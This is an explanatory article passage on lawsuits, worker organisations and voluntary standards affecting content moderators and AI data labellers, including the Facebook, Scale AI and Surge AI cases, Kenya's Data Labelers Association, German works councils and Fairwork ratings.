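In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a class action by American moderators over mental harm, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covered about 11,250 people who had moderated for its contractors in four states. Each was to get at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could claim more, up to $50,000 in the most serious cases. An equal split would have given each person about $4,600 before legal fees.

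Facebook also agreed to changes at its American contractors, including access to licensed counsellors and tools that mute videos or show them in black and white. The deal did not cover moderators in other countries. The 185 in Kenya are asking for about $390,000 each, or about $72 million in total, more than Facebook paid to settle with all 11,250 Americans. YouTube settled a similar but much smaller case in 2022 for about $4.3 million.

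Crowd workers have had less success with claims about pay. In 2012 Christopher Otey sued CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, for paying less than the minimum wage. The company settled for about $585,000, so the court never decided whether its workers were employees.

Recent suits against data vendors raise the same question. Former Scale AI workers have brought wage claims, and in January 2025 a group sued the company over psychological harm from writing and judging disturbing prompts. Scale AI said it would defend itself. In May 2025 workers filed a class action against Surge AI, another data vendor, alleging misclassification. The allegations are unproven and would remain so if the cases settled.

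Many of the suits are in California because the law there helps the workers. A company that hires someone as a contractor generally has to show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade. A data vendor would struggle to meet the second condition in particular, since producing data is its usual business. But platforms often require workers to settle disputes individually through private arbitration, and few people would go through that for a few hundred dollars.

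US federal regulators have done little. The Department of Labor investigated whether Scale AI complied with wage law but dropped the investigation in May 2025.

### Worker organisations

Koebler reports that Michael Geoffrey Asia spent eight hours a day in Kenya annotating pornography frame by frame, then worked a second job posing as a sex chatbot. He developed insomnia and PTSD, and quit. He is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which wants better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. In February 2026, it held one of its largest events so far in a Nairobi park to sign up members.

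The association has made its members' complaints much better known, but there is no clear evidence yet that it has raised anyone's pay. Its task is harder because clients can move the work elsewhere. A campaign won Google's American raters a pay rise in 2023, but such gains are fragile, and Google ended its contract with Appen, one of the raters' vendors, the following year.

Moderators in Germany have firmer legal rights. Employees at TikTok and at the outsourcing firms Majorel and Telus have set up works councils, elected bodies that represent staff inside a company. A German employer has to consult its works council before each dismissal and needs the council's agreement to introduce software that monitors staff. In a mass layoff, the council can force the company to negotiate compensation, but it cannot stop the company from closing the department. When TikTok planned to replace its Berlin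 moderators with AI and outside contractors, the moderators went on strike in July 2025 for more severance pay and longer notice.

Works councils represent employees, so they cannot help a freelancer on Outlier. Competition law keeps some freelancers from bargaining together. Article 3 of the ILO Convention could eventually help them, because it applies the right to collective bargaining to platform workers whatever their employment status.

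Data Workers United, launched in late November 2026, tries to connect these groups. More than 100 people attended its first online meeting, according to *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*. One attendee asked how to organise where no community exists, and an experienced worker from Venezuela suggested starting by talking to others and gathering information. Over the next two years, the initiative plans to offer training and support in labour disputes, and it hopes to hold a world congress in autumn 2027.

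The DAIR Institute, a research group, and Superrr, a Berlin non-profit, run the initiative with data workers from countries including Argentina, Brazil and Kenya. The money comes from a philanthropic organisation in the network of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, and his wife Pam. Outside funding lets people who could not afford union dues take part, but a donor can withdraw more easily than thousands of members. The initiative is too new to have changed anyone's working conditions.

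### Voluntary standards

Fairwork rates companies on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each of these five principles is worth up to two points, one for meeting a basic standard and one for meeting a more demanding one, so the maximum score is ten. A company gets a point only if there is enough evidence that it meets the standard, so a low score can mean either bad conditions or missing evidence. Fairwork shows companies what they would need to change to score higher, and some have rewritten their policies as a result, though the effect on workers' earnings is harder to verify than the new policies themselves.

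Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large technology companies, has written guidelines for developers that buy data work. They recommend paying at least a local living wage, running a pilot before the main project and giving workers a way to ask questions. A pilot could be particularly useful, because a developer that sees a task takes ten minutes instead of five can correct the price before thousands of people do it. Google DeepMind adopted a version of the guidelines in 2022.

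Companies tend to prefer voluntary standards to laws because they can adapt them to each project and abandon them if costs rise, which is also why workers cannot rely on them. A labeller who earns less than a living wage cannot sue a developer for ignoring a voluntary guideline, and she may not know which developer uses her work.

Standards have more force when clients write them into contracts. If Amazon required the labelling firms it recommends to meet a minimum Fairwork score as well as pass a cybersecurity check, a firm that withheld pay would risk losing business.
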